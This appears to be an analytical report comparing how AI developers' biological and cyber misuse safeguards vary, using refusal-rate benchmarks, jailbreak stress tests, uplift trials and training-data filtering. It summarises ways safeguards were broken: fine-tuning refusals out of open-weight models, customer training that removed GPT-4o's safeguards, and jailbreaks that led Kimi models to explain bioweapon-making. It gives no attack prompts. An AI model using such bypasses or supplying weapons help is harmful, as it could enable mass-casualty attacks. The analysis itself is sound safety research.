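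OpenAI launched its layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. It rated GPT-5, and later GPT-5.6, "High" for biological risk, according to The Next Web. Google added precautionary safeguards when Gemini 3 Pro reached its alert threshold in November. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* mentions that a leading lab more recently delayed a launch until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards.

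Refusal rates rose at roughly the same time. On SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, Marshall and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused 9–12% of hazardous questions, while its Gemini 3 models refused 45–54%. OpenAI's rates rose from 11–26% for the GPT-4 series to 47–73% for the GPT-5 series.

OpenAI's record is less clear-cut than those ranges suggest. It released o3 in April 2025, three months before the layered defences, yet the model refused 73.1% of the questions, about as many as GPT-5. OpenAI may have strengthened o3's safeguards before SecureBio tested it in 2026, or it may have trained o3 to be cautious well before it judged its models dangerous.

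### Strict and lax models from one company

The best evidence for the argument comes from comparing Anthropic's own models. The company launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 together, but Opus 4 refused just over 90% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, while Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%. In the next generation, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both refused just over 90%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%.

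All these models came from the same company, with the same leadership and access to the same classifiers, so a difference in conscience or know-how can't explain the gap. Marshall and colleagues attribute it to the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic concentrated on its most capable models.

Sonnet 4's refusal rate was similar to those of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which were both under 30%. Since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and still had the best overall results, a low refusal rate is not enough to identify a careless developer. One would also need to know how much the model could help an attacker.

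Cost might explain part of the pattern, since classifiers are relatively expensive to run on a small model like Haiku 4.5. It is a weaker explanation for Sonnet 4, because Anthropic protected Sonnet 4.5, the next model in the same line.

OpenAI's models fit the argument less well. GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the hazardous questions and GPT-5 mini 46.9%, but the even smaller GPT-5 nano refused 59.6%. Refusals also did not keep rising as the flagship models improved. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology knowledge tests but refused only 66% of high-risk requests. Direct refusals are only part of OpenAI's protection, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol. Still, OpenAI added protection around the time it declared its models dangerous, then did not make them refuse more as they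 became more capable, which suggests that a threshold triggers a one-time increase in protection rather than a continuing one.

### Flagships that broke cheaply

In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were easy to break, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. This seems to count against the argument that capability determines protection, which implies that flagship models of similar ability should be about equally hard to break. But the four models were not equally capable, so differences in ability could explain some of the gap.

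GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro can be compared more directly in biology. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored every human expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. Sol later did the same with a higher score, so the two models are only roughly matched. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol and many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had classed Sol as "High", while Google had placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical threshold.

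A defender of the argument could reply that each threshold applies to a single danger, and that Grok and Gemini, by Gleave's account, held up better in biology than in FAR.AI's other areas. Perhaps Google and xAI protected their models where they saw a real hazard and neglected areas where they saw less. This would explain the results only if the models were much less useful for chemical weapons or explosives than for biological weapons, and FAR.AI did not test whether they were.

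The timing of Gemini 3.1 Pro's filter is another problem for the argument. Google reported precautionary safeguards for the model in February 2026, but the filter was not blocking anything in SecureBio's May run. By July it had raised the model's BioTIER refusal rate. The model kept its name and presumably its abilities, so something other than growing capability must have prompted Google to add the filter when it did. Google may have reassessed the danger, or the filter may have taken months to build.

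### Followers at the leaders' earlier level

Followers do trail the leaders in biology. *BioStudyBench* (2026) set AI agents 25 tasks based on biomedical studies that appeared after the models were trained. With data and tools, four closed models passed 89% of the tasks on average and four open-weight models passed 70%. The DeepSeek team acknowledges in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its strongest model lags the leading proprietary ones on tests of academic knowledge. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a science newsletter, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models are about four months behind, but the newsletter warns that the estimate defines catching up generously.

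Whether DeepSeek has passed Claude Opus 4 matters more here than whether it trails the newest Claude. Anthropic's threshold for safeguards was at about Opus 4's level in May 2025, and a developer that catches up to that level can no longer argue that its model is too weak to need them.

The Virology Capabilities Test allows a rough comparison of models with those earlier leaders. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that human virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties. The table combines the BioTIER refusal rates with test scores from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* page.

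| Model | Virology score | Hazardous questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | just over 90% |
| OpenAI o3 | 44% | 73.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 43% | just over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | just over 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 9% to 12% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 37% | 72.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 35% | 65% or more |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic judged below ASL-3, scored 31%. Anthropic did not set its threshold using this score alone, but the models it protected scored 40% or more.

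Capability can't explain much of the variation in the table. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini score within three points of one another in virology, but their refusal rates range from about 10% to over 90%. The comparison is imperfect because developers may have changed a model's safeguards between its release and SecureBio's test.

For open-weight models, the best comparison comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which Reflection AI compared its first release, Beam, with 12 other open-weight models. It used only the virology questions that need no images, on which human experts scored 21.1%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 52%, Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 scored about 50%, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%. Questions without images may be easier for models, so these scores can't be compared directly with those in the table above. Still, they are well over twice the human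 score, as Opus 4.5's was on the full test, and the questions without images would have to be much easier for these models to fall below Anthropic's threshold on the full test.

Reflection AI also ran BioTIER on the same 13 models. Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Kimi models and GLM-5.2 each refused at most 35.9%. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro are unusually well suited to comparison because they have the same virology score and anyone can download either one. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, so its higher refusal rate didn't come from refusing legitimate biology questions.

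Reflection AI was testing its own product. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model refused 61.3% of the time in Reflection AI's run and 47.1% in SecureBio's, so either Reflection AI's graders were more inclined to count a response as a refusal or its settings produced more refusals. This doesn't much affect the comparison between Beam and DeepSeek, because the gap between them is too large and the same graders judged both.

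Other tests put Moonshot close to developers that had already acted. On a test about pathogens that worry biosecurity experts, Reflection AI measured 60% for Kimi K3. SecureBio had measured 64.7% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI treated as "High". On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard*, Kimi K3 scored 72.6%, Grok 4.6 72.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 71.1%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places Kimi K3 very near the general frontier when it came out.

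Limited capability was a much better excuse for DeepSeek's weak safeguards in 2025 than it was by the time of V4 Pro, a year after Opus 4. DeepSeek V3.1 refused only 5.6% of BioTIER's hazardous questions, even though CAISI measured it at 79.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Opus 4 at 78.8%. But GPQA scores are a poor guide to whether a model could help with a weapon, and Amodei had said that DeepSeek's model was not yet dangerous. V4 Pro was about level with Grok 4.3 on Epoch AI's general capability index, and Grok's developer had been using biology filters since 2025.

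The capability argument is more plausible for Mistral and for Meta's older models. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives GPQA scores of 47.5% for Mistral Small 3.1, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 50% for GPT-4o, compared with 75.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4 series also refused few hazardous questions, so low refusal rates were normal for models of that strength. But the three Mistral models in BioTIER are larger and newer than Mistral Small 3.1, and they may be too capable for the argument to apply.

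The followers behaved differently. Google and xAI, which host their models, added safeguards as those models became more capable, although FAR.AI could still break them easily. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to have passed the capability level at which Anthropic added safeguards, without adding comparable refusals. Both release open weights, which might separately explain their choice, but Reflection AI also released open weights.

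### Who decides that a model is dangerous

Leading developers add safeguards when they cross their capability thresholds partly because their own policies require it. If "capable" means that a developer says it has crossed its threshold, the claim that safeguards follow capability is close to true by definition, and it can be used to excuse any developer that has made no such statement. DeepSeek, for example, had published no framework by September 2025, so it had no threshold to cross.

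Developers also differ in how much evidence of risk they require before adding safeguards. Anthropic added them to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help an attacker. That July, Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, reached a similar finding about 18 models, including two from DeepSeek. It could not rule out that most of them were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, which calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. One of the DeepSeek models, R1-0528, scored 76.9% on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, the highest in the group and close to the human experts' 79%. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August.

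SpaceXAI called Grok 4.5's dangerous knowledge "sub-threshold", while OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High". Yet Grok scored 65.5% on the virology test in SpaceXAI's own run, and SecureBio measured about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two teams may have used different questions and settings, so Grok is not necessarily better at virology. But an outsider can't tell from these documents why only GPT-5.6 Sol needed the stricter category.

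Reflection AI uses yet another kind of threshold. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological risk, meaning the model does not materially expand the danger compared with similar open-weight models. This makes some sense, because withholding Beam would not remove Kimi K3 from the internet. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could release a slightly stronger model than the last and correctly conclude that it had added little risk. Together, they could far exceed any fixed danger level without any developer crossing its own threshold. Beam's fairly strong refusals also count against the capability argument, since Reflection AI trained them into a model it rated as adding little risk.

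Pressure can influence these judgements even in a conscientious company. Anthropic's testers decided that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below ASL-3 while competitors were rushing to release models and investors were about to commit billions. The testers may well have been right, and Amodei gave them extra time. Adler adds that Anthropic appears to have weakened its commitments on securing models like Opus 4 just in time to comply with them.

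A developer with less to lose from a bad decision could test less thoroughly, set a higher capability threshold or never set one. It would then report, perhaps sincerely, that its model needed no further protection. Its safeguards would be weak because its incentives were weak, although the developer would cite low capability in its own documents.

### Whether the models help real people

Followers would have a good defence if models at the leaders' thresholds were not actually dangerous. The strongest evidence for that defence is the randomized trial cited by Marshall and colleagues, in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in the laboratory. The researchers preregistered the trial, and the investigators were blinded. However, many participants, with and without AI, failed to complete the whole workflow, which reduced the trial's power to detect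 a difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI introduced their stricter safeguards for the generation of models that includes those from mid-2025. The leaders therefore acted before anyone had shown a clear effect on novices in a laboratory. This was a reasonable precaution, since the first proof may come from an attack. Without that evidence, though, a follower with a model at the same level could have disagreed without being reckless.

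Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial with newer models. It recruited 20 people with no science or engineering background and gave ten of them a pre-launch version of Beam and the other ten Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using only the assigned model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam users and 6.6 for Kimi users, but a single Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

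Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Its trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without AI. Ten people per model is also too few to estimate how often a novice does unusually well. For catastrophic misuse, the one participant who scored 56 matters more than the eight who scored zero. However, nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, where even a high-scoring plan might fail.

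Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do, and they face fewer practical obstacles. SecureBio's specialists judged that a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although people still had to supply judgement and perspective. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team reports that the team has validated AI-written protocols in a laboratory. These findings make the hazard more plausible, but they don't measure how much likelier an attack becomes. They don't contradict the results of the novice trials, which concerned less advanced uses.

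### A comparison at matched capability

To determine how much capability explains differences in safeguards, one group of testers would need to measure ability and protection separately, on the same models and at the same date. To measure ability, they would need versions that don't refuse. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's pathogen questions, so its raw score would understate its knowledge. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without refusals, and other developers would have to do the same for their hosted models. Testers could train the refusals out of open-weight models themselves.

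Researchers would then need a trial with a control group working without AI, to find how capable a model must be to give material help. To measure protection, they could run the same jailbreaks against every model as released and report results for biology separately from those for other weapons. They should include older models and record when each developer added or changed safeguards.

If safeguards follow capability, models that give an attacker equal help should be about equally hard to break, whoever made them, and each developer's protection should rise at about the same level of danger. If the gap in protection between models like Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro remains when we compare models that give attackers equal help, capability cannot be the cause.

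## The argument that open-weight release explains the weakest protection

Most of the lowest scores on BioTIER belong to open-weight models, and Marshall and colleagues found none that refused even half of the hazardous questions. Defenders of open release can explain this without assuming carelessness, because a developer that publishes weights gives up its classifiers, account monitoring and vetting of users.

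Refusal training remains in a model's weights after release, but a determined user can remove it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so an attacker may not have to remove the training themselves. A developer could care about misuse and still see little point in teaching an open model to refuse, in which case its low score would reflect how it releases models.

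The argument is right that little protection remains once someone downloads a model. It explains less convincingly why some developers do so much less than others, because protection varies greatly among open-weight models and some hosted models refuse as little as open-weight ones.

### The case for publishing weights

Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, defends openness in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It argues that people should be able to inspect and change the assumptions built into a model, and that without strong open models a few labs would hold most of the expertise. Open weights also help safety researchers, who relied largely on studying them to learn how shallow refusal training is.

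Open models can also help defenders. Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), a reprint of a BBC report, mentions that the AI company Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to understand a hack that OpenAI's agents turned out to have carried out.

Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that an attacker who has a model's published weights still needs enough computing power to run it and software that gives it useful tools. The post defends open models but concedes that they are harder to defend on hacking than they were on biology in the days of GPT-4, because the weakness of today's computer systems is much less hypothetical.

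Withholding weights may also delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes an estimate by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, that two recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A delay of that length helps more with patching software than with developing a new vaccine.

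Some defenders of open release accept that it would kill people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. But the author worries more about a later AI takeover, which open models could make less likely by speeding up safety research and making society more aware of AI. The author thinks these effects could easily outweigh the deaths, although nobody can measure either with any confidence.

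These arguments support publishing some models, but a developer still has to decide how dangerous a model it will publish. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety, and Thinking Machines also wants to widen access in stages. One such stage is a service it sells that lets customers train a model further while the company keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who misuses it. Such services carry their own risks, since FAR.AI used customer training to remove GPT-4o's safeguards in 2025.

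### Testing a model before letting it go

If users can remove a model's refusals, the most useful test before release measures how much the model would help an attacker without them. Developers differ widely in how much of this testing they have done.

| Developer and model | What it tested | Result | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Whether the model helped teams plan mock attacks | No significant advantage | Supported release |
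| DeepSeek, R1 (January 2025) | Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks | "Moderate" safety without outside filters | None evident; published eight months later |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | The most dangerous version its own staff could train | Mostly below OpenAI's o3 | Supported release |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling (2026) | Versions trained not to refuse | Comparable to existing open models | Supported release |
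| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Hacking ability with and without attack material in training | 81% with the material removed, 90.5% with it | Released the weaker version |

OpenAI went furthest. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss further until its refusal rate was close to zero, without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

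On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. SecureBio's tests gave OpenAI's case weaker support. On those, the model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 when both could browse the web.

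OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. Its estimate of the increase was probably too high, if anything, because it had not given its rivals' models the same dangerous training.

The argument is weakest in its choice of o3 as the standard. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, so a model at o3's level seemed acceptable to publish. But o3 did about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test as Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released under its stricter safeguards. By Anthropic's standard, a model of roughly that ability needed classifiers, and a developer cannot force people who download a model to run them. Anthropic could therefore have decided, from the same test results, to keep gpt-oss closed.

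Thinking Machines followed a similar plan with Inkling. It trained versions to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them, while FAR.AI, an outside tester, covered the same areas. The company reports that removing the refusals gave users no help beyond what other open models already offered, but it gives no scores. It judged Inkling against existing open models, as Reflection AI did with Beam, and that baseline rises with every release. Thinking Machines acknowledges part of the problem, calling such a finding "important but not sufficient", and says it also considered whether Inkling was easier to use or customize.

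Before releasing Llama 3, Meta gave pairs of participants six hours to write plans for a fictional biological or chemical attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had the model. Meta found no significant difference between the two groups' plans and judged the risk of release to be low. That was a reasonable conclusion for a 2024 model, but it is weak evidence about newer ones.

DeepSeek's tests, published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, measured how safely the model answered harmful requests in general, not how much it could help someone build a weapon. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o, and as superior when the company's "risk control system" screened the exchange.

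This partly supports the open-weight argument, because DeepSeek had built protection for its hosted service that people who downloaded R1 did not get. But it also means the company knew the downloadable version was less protected.

Less is known about other open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison found no published results from biological or chemical tests for Meta's later Llama 4 or Z.ai's GLM-4, and it did not cover Alibaba or Mistral.

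### Removing knowledge from the training data

Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data is the most promising way to make protection last after someone downloads the model. An attacker can fairly cheaply train a model to stop refusing, but teaching it a subject it never learned takes expertise and suitable data.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this idea. Researchers from AISI and the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out documents about biological threats. The filtered models did worse on questions about dangerous biology, with no visible loss elsewhere. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected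 by older methods that developers apply after the main training.

The researchers themselves found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. An attacker would have to find that information first, so filtering is still useful, but it protects least against people who already know where to look.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to much larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in that experiment. Thinking Machines calls the early evidence promising but worries that a capable model could use general reasoning to work out some of what its developer removed.

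OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and also cut several ordinary biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. With refusals trained out of both, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as one would expect from its general ability.

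The two results are compatible. Halving a dataset still leaves thousands of documents to learn from, and a fact may need to appear only a few times for a model to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* instead tried to remove the dangerous subject altogether. The comparison with o4-mini therefore suggests that removing only some biology data in general achieves little, but it doesn't show that a narrow and thorough filter would fail.

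Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. Thinking Machines argues that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which conditions and reagents work, that a model learns from specific documents. Hacking depends more on general programming skill, which a developer cannot remove without ruining the product.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in October 2026. This might matter because CAISI and AISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. K3 was still well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5.

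Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data and published the results. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account unusually frank for a launch post.

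Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, but the cut was small. It reduced the new model's gain over K3 from about 57 percentage points to about 48, or by roughly a sixth. The released model was still more than twice as successful as the model whose safeguards had worried the two governments' testers.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that to below it, so Moonshot met its aim on this test. But the limit this aim sets depends on what DeepSeek releases. If DeepSeek's next open model is better at hacking, Moonshot could release a more dangerous model and still meet the aim.

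The cuts may also be easier to undo than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training on top. The new model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original data, and Moonshot could only decide what to add. The 90.5% version is a rough guide to what someone with similar data and a large computing budget could recover.

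The evidence above concerns hacking. The best outside evidence about Kimi and biological weapons comes from Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems. In July 2026 it jailbroke two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told the BBC that once the jailbreak worked, the model would discuss any topic and offer suggestions unprompted. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would work, and it gains business from findings like this one.

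Moonshot opened an internal review and replied that its own tests had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests. That is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's results, in which K2.6 refused fewer than 30% of hazardous questions. Both could be right if Moonshot's tests use more direct questions than SecureBio's. FAR.AI later found that K3.1 Pro refused direct requests almost every time, but that its safeguards failed against a simple bypass.

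Open weights don't fully explain the Mindgard result. Mindgard believed that a jailbroken K2.6 could let attackers run code on the system's own computing resources, which suggests that Mindgard was testing a hosted version. Moonshot can run a filter on the models it hosts. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's service with a filter running and on another company's servers without one. If a filter was running when Mindgard tested K2.6 and K3 Swarm, it didn't stop the jailbreak.

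Open weights do make such weaknesses harder to fix. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, which examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, points out that a developer cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. After a report like Mindgard's, Moonshot can fix its own service but not the downloaded copies of K2.6.

### How much a missing filter explains

Google's addition of a filter to Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a good estimate of how much protection an open-weight developer gives up. In SecureBio's May 2026 run, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. Gemini then had only the kind of protection that remains when someone downloads a model, and it scored about the same as the larger gpt-oss. By July, nearly all its refusals came from the filter, and its refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points.

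A result from one model doesn't show how much filters help in general, but 28 points is a large effect. An effect that size would explain much of the gap between gpt-oss and the better hosted models, so open-weight release gives OpenAI a fair excuse for gpt-oss's middling score.

Open-weight release is a weak explanation for DeepSeek's lack of protection. Anyone can download either DeepSeek-V3.1 or the larger gpt-oss, but in SecureBio's test DeepSeek's model refused 5.6% of the questions and OpenAI's refused 47.1%. Even the smaller gpt-oss, at 37.1%, refused more than any open model from another developer. OpenAI and Reflection AI, the maker of Beam, faced the same technical limits as DeepSeek and still trained their models to refuse.

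Hosted models can also score very badly, as Google's Gemini 2.5 models did, even though Google could have added a filter at any time.

Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 3 but offered Medium 3.1 only through hosted services and private licences. All three Mistral models in the test, including these two, refused only about 10% of the questions, so Mistral evidently did no more to protect Medium 3.1 than Large 3. If open release explained Mistral's poor results, Medium 3.1 should have refused noticeably more.

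A defender could reply that the differences between open models hardly matter, because OpenAI's staff reduced gpt-oss's refusals almost to zero. Against an attacker who can do the same, refusal rates of 47.1% and 5.6% offer nearly equal protection, and the risk depends on how much dangerous knowledge the model has. This is the best point in the argument's favour, and it means that a refusal rate is a poor guide to how dangerous an open model is when a skilled attacker uses it.

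But many people never alter a model. Few could run one as large as Kimi K3 at home, so most of its users presumably reach it through Moonshot or another host. For someone who simply types in a question, it matters whether the model refuses half the time or almost never. Refusal training also takes fairly few resources and need not make a model less useful, since Beam still answered nearly all of SecureBio's harmless questions. A very low refusal rate is therefore some evidence that the developer made little effort, even if a high rate doesn't guarantee much protection.

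### Open release as a business decision

Developers choose whether to release a model's weights, although the open-weight argument treats release as a fixed condition they have to work around. They know which safeguards they will lose by releasing the weights, and they can choose differently for different models. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss but kept its more capable models on its own servers.

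Open release can bring in money. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API before it published the weights. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Moonshot released K3's weights under a licence that imposes commercial obligations on larger companies that sell access to the model. Giving a model away may also be the quickest way for a company that trails the leaders to get people to use it. A company can have these ordinary business reasons and also sincerely believe in openness.

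Download figures don't suggest that people avoid open-weight models that refuse too much. Such avoidance would give developers a commercial reason to leave refusals out. CAISI reported that a month after its release, people had downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only 10% as often as R1 and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss at the same age. This implies that gpt-oss had roughly twice R1's downloads in its first month, or more, despite refusing far more. OpenAI's fame and the smaller size of its models probably explain much of the difference, but stronger refusals clearly did not keep people away.

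Open-weight developers could also use their licences to require safeguards. Moonshot's K3 licence sets commercial terms for large companies that host the model, and it could also require them to run a biological-weapons filter. An attacker running a private copy would ignore this requirement, but a large cloud company would probably comply.

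## The argument that customers reward protection, and what users and businesses did

If customers prefer well-protected models, developers have a commercial reason to build them even where no law requires it. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued in December 2025 that customers do prefer them. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said, according to WIRED's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits and jailbreaks to a carmaker's crash tests, which look alarming but can persuade a buyer that the company has fixed the problem. She also said that Anthropic's products were setting something like minimum safety standards for the market.

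Her brother Dario, the chief executive, made a similar case to Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said, whereas companies that sell to consumers are tempted to make addictive products and fill them with advertising. Kahn agrees that safety helps Anthropic sell to businesses. He reports that many customers feel Claude is harder to push into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon. An August analysis in Fortune (2026) criticized Anthropic's talk of danger but accepted that the message had worked on engineers, safety researchers, investors and enterprise buyers.

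This argument works only if buyers count protection against weapons as part of safety and care about it enough to change what they buy, which takes more than a general preference for safe suppliers.

### What buyers mean by safety

Customers who praise Anthropic's safety mostly describe protection for themselves. A manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that Salesforce's clients, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers trust Claude to work, giving as examples that it follows instructions and rarely makes things up.

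Other buyers talk about performance, including Elon Musk, whose company makes the competing Grok models. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his reason for adding Claude to the company's Grok Bot. The table combines that case with others from Kahn and VentureBeat.

| Customer | What it did | Reason or benefit reported |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Moved closer to Anthropic | Its clients felt Claude was more secure |
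| Palo Alto Networks | Gave Claude to 2,500 developers | Anthropic's emphasis on safety and security |
| Figma | Built a design tool on Claude | Quality of the code |
| Microsoft | Switched parts of Copilot from OpenAI to Claude | Better with spreadsheets and presentations |
| Novo Nordisk | Built a system for clinical trial reports | Minutes of work instead of 12 to 15 weeks |
| Musk's Grok Bot | Added Claude Opus 5.5 | Most likely to give "the best outcome" |

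These examples are not a fair sample, because journalists and Anthropic's own staff picked most of them. The examples come largely from people trying to show that safety attracts customers, yet none of the customers named a weapons safeguard as the reason for its choice.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a broader survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, supports the same conclusion. Executives who used Anthropic for programming and data analysis consistently cited its rapid gains in capability. Those who preferred closed models cited the pace of improvement, their own shortage of AI staff and data security. About 65% preferred to buy from their existing suppliers when they could, because of trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing.

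Protection against misuse is not among these reasons, though the executives may not have had the option to choose it. The sample also wasn't random, and Wang and colleagues work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. A survey in which buyers ranked misuse protection separately from privacy, security and reliability would be much better evidence.

Customers could still reward protection against weapons misuse by accident. A company with a public chatbot wants a model that strangers can't easily talk into insulting people, and training a model to resist such manipulation may also make it better at refusing weapons requests. I suspect this effect is real but limited. A classifier built to recognize dangerous biology doesn't stop a chatbot from leaking customer records. And a company that uses a model only to write its own software has less reason to want one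 that resists manipulation, because strangers don't talk to it.

### Why Anthropic sells well

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 44% of companies used Anthropic's models in production by January 2026, and that share had grown more since May 2025 than any other frontier developer's. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards that May, so the timing is consistent with the argument that customers reward protection. But Opus 4 was also more capable than its predecessors, and businesses might have bought it just as readily without those safeguards.

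Kahn writes that Claude has been winning customers "largely because it performs better" at tasks they care about, above all programming, although his article's headline is about safety helping Anthropic win over big business. He also credits Amazon, which invested in Anthropic and made Claude easy to use on its cloud. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey ran Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, both among the strictest models in SecureBio's test, so a company that chose either one purely for its ability also got the safeguards.

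Google also gained customers between May 2025 and January 2026, which makes it harder to credit safeguards for customer growth. For most of that time, its main models were from the Gemini 2.5 series, which refused very few of SecureBio's hazardous questions. OpenAI, with refusal rates between Google's and Anthropic's, remained the most widely used, at 78% of companies. Three developers are too few for a statistical test, but businesses clearly did not avoid Google over its low refusal rate on biology questions.

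They could hardly have done so, since SecureBio published those rates only in 2026. Many buyers also have little time to investigate. In a survey of business users that Fortune (2026) reported in March, a third said their main obstacle was a lack of capacity to research and test new tools. Such buyers are likely to rely on a developer's reputation, which can be better than its safeguards deserve. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses Anthropic of having used a "veneer of safety" as marketing.

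Khlaaf's main complaint is that Anthropic has worried too much about possible catastrophes and too little about everyday harms such as chatbot errors. If she is right, Anthropic's priorities don't closely match what its customers say they want, which would suggest that something other than customer demand led it to build weapons safeguards.

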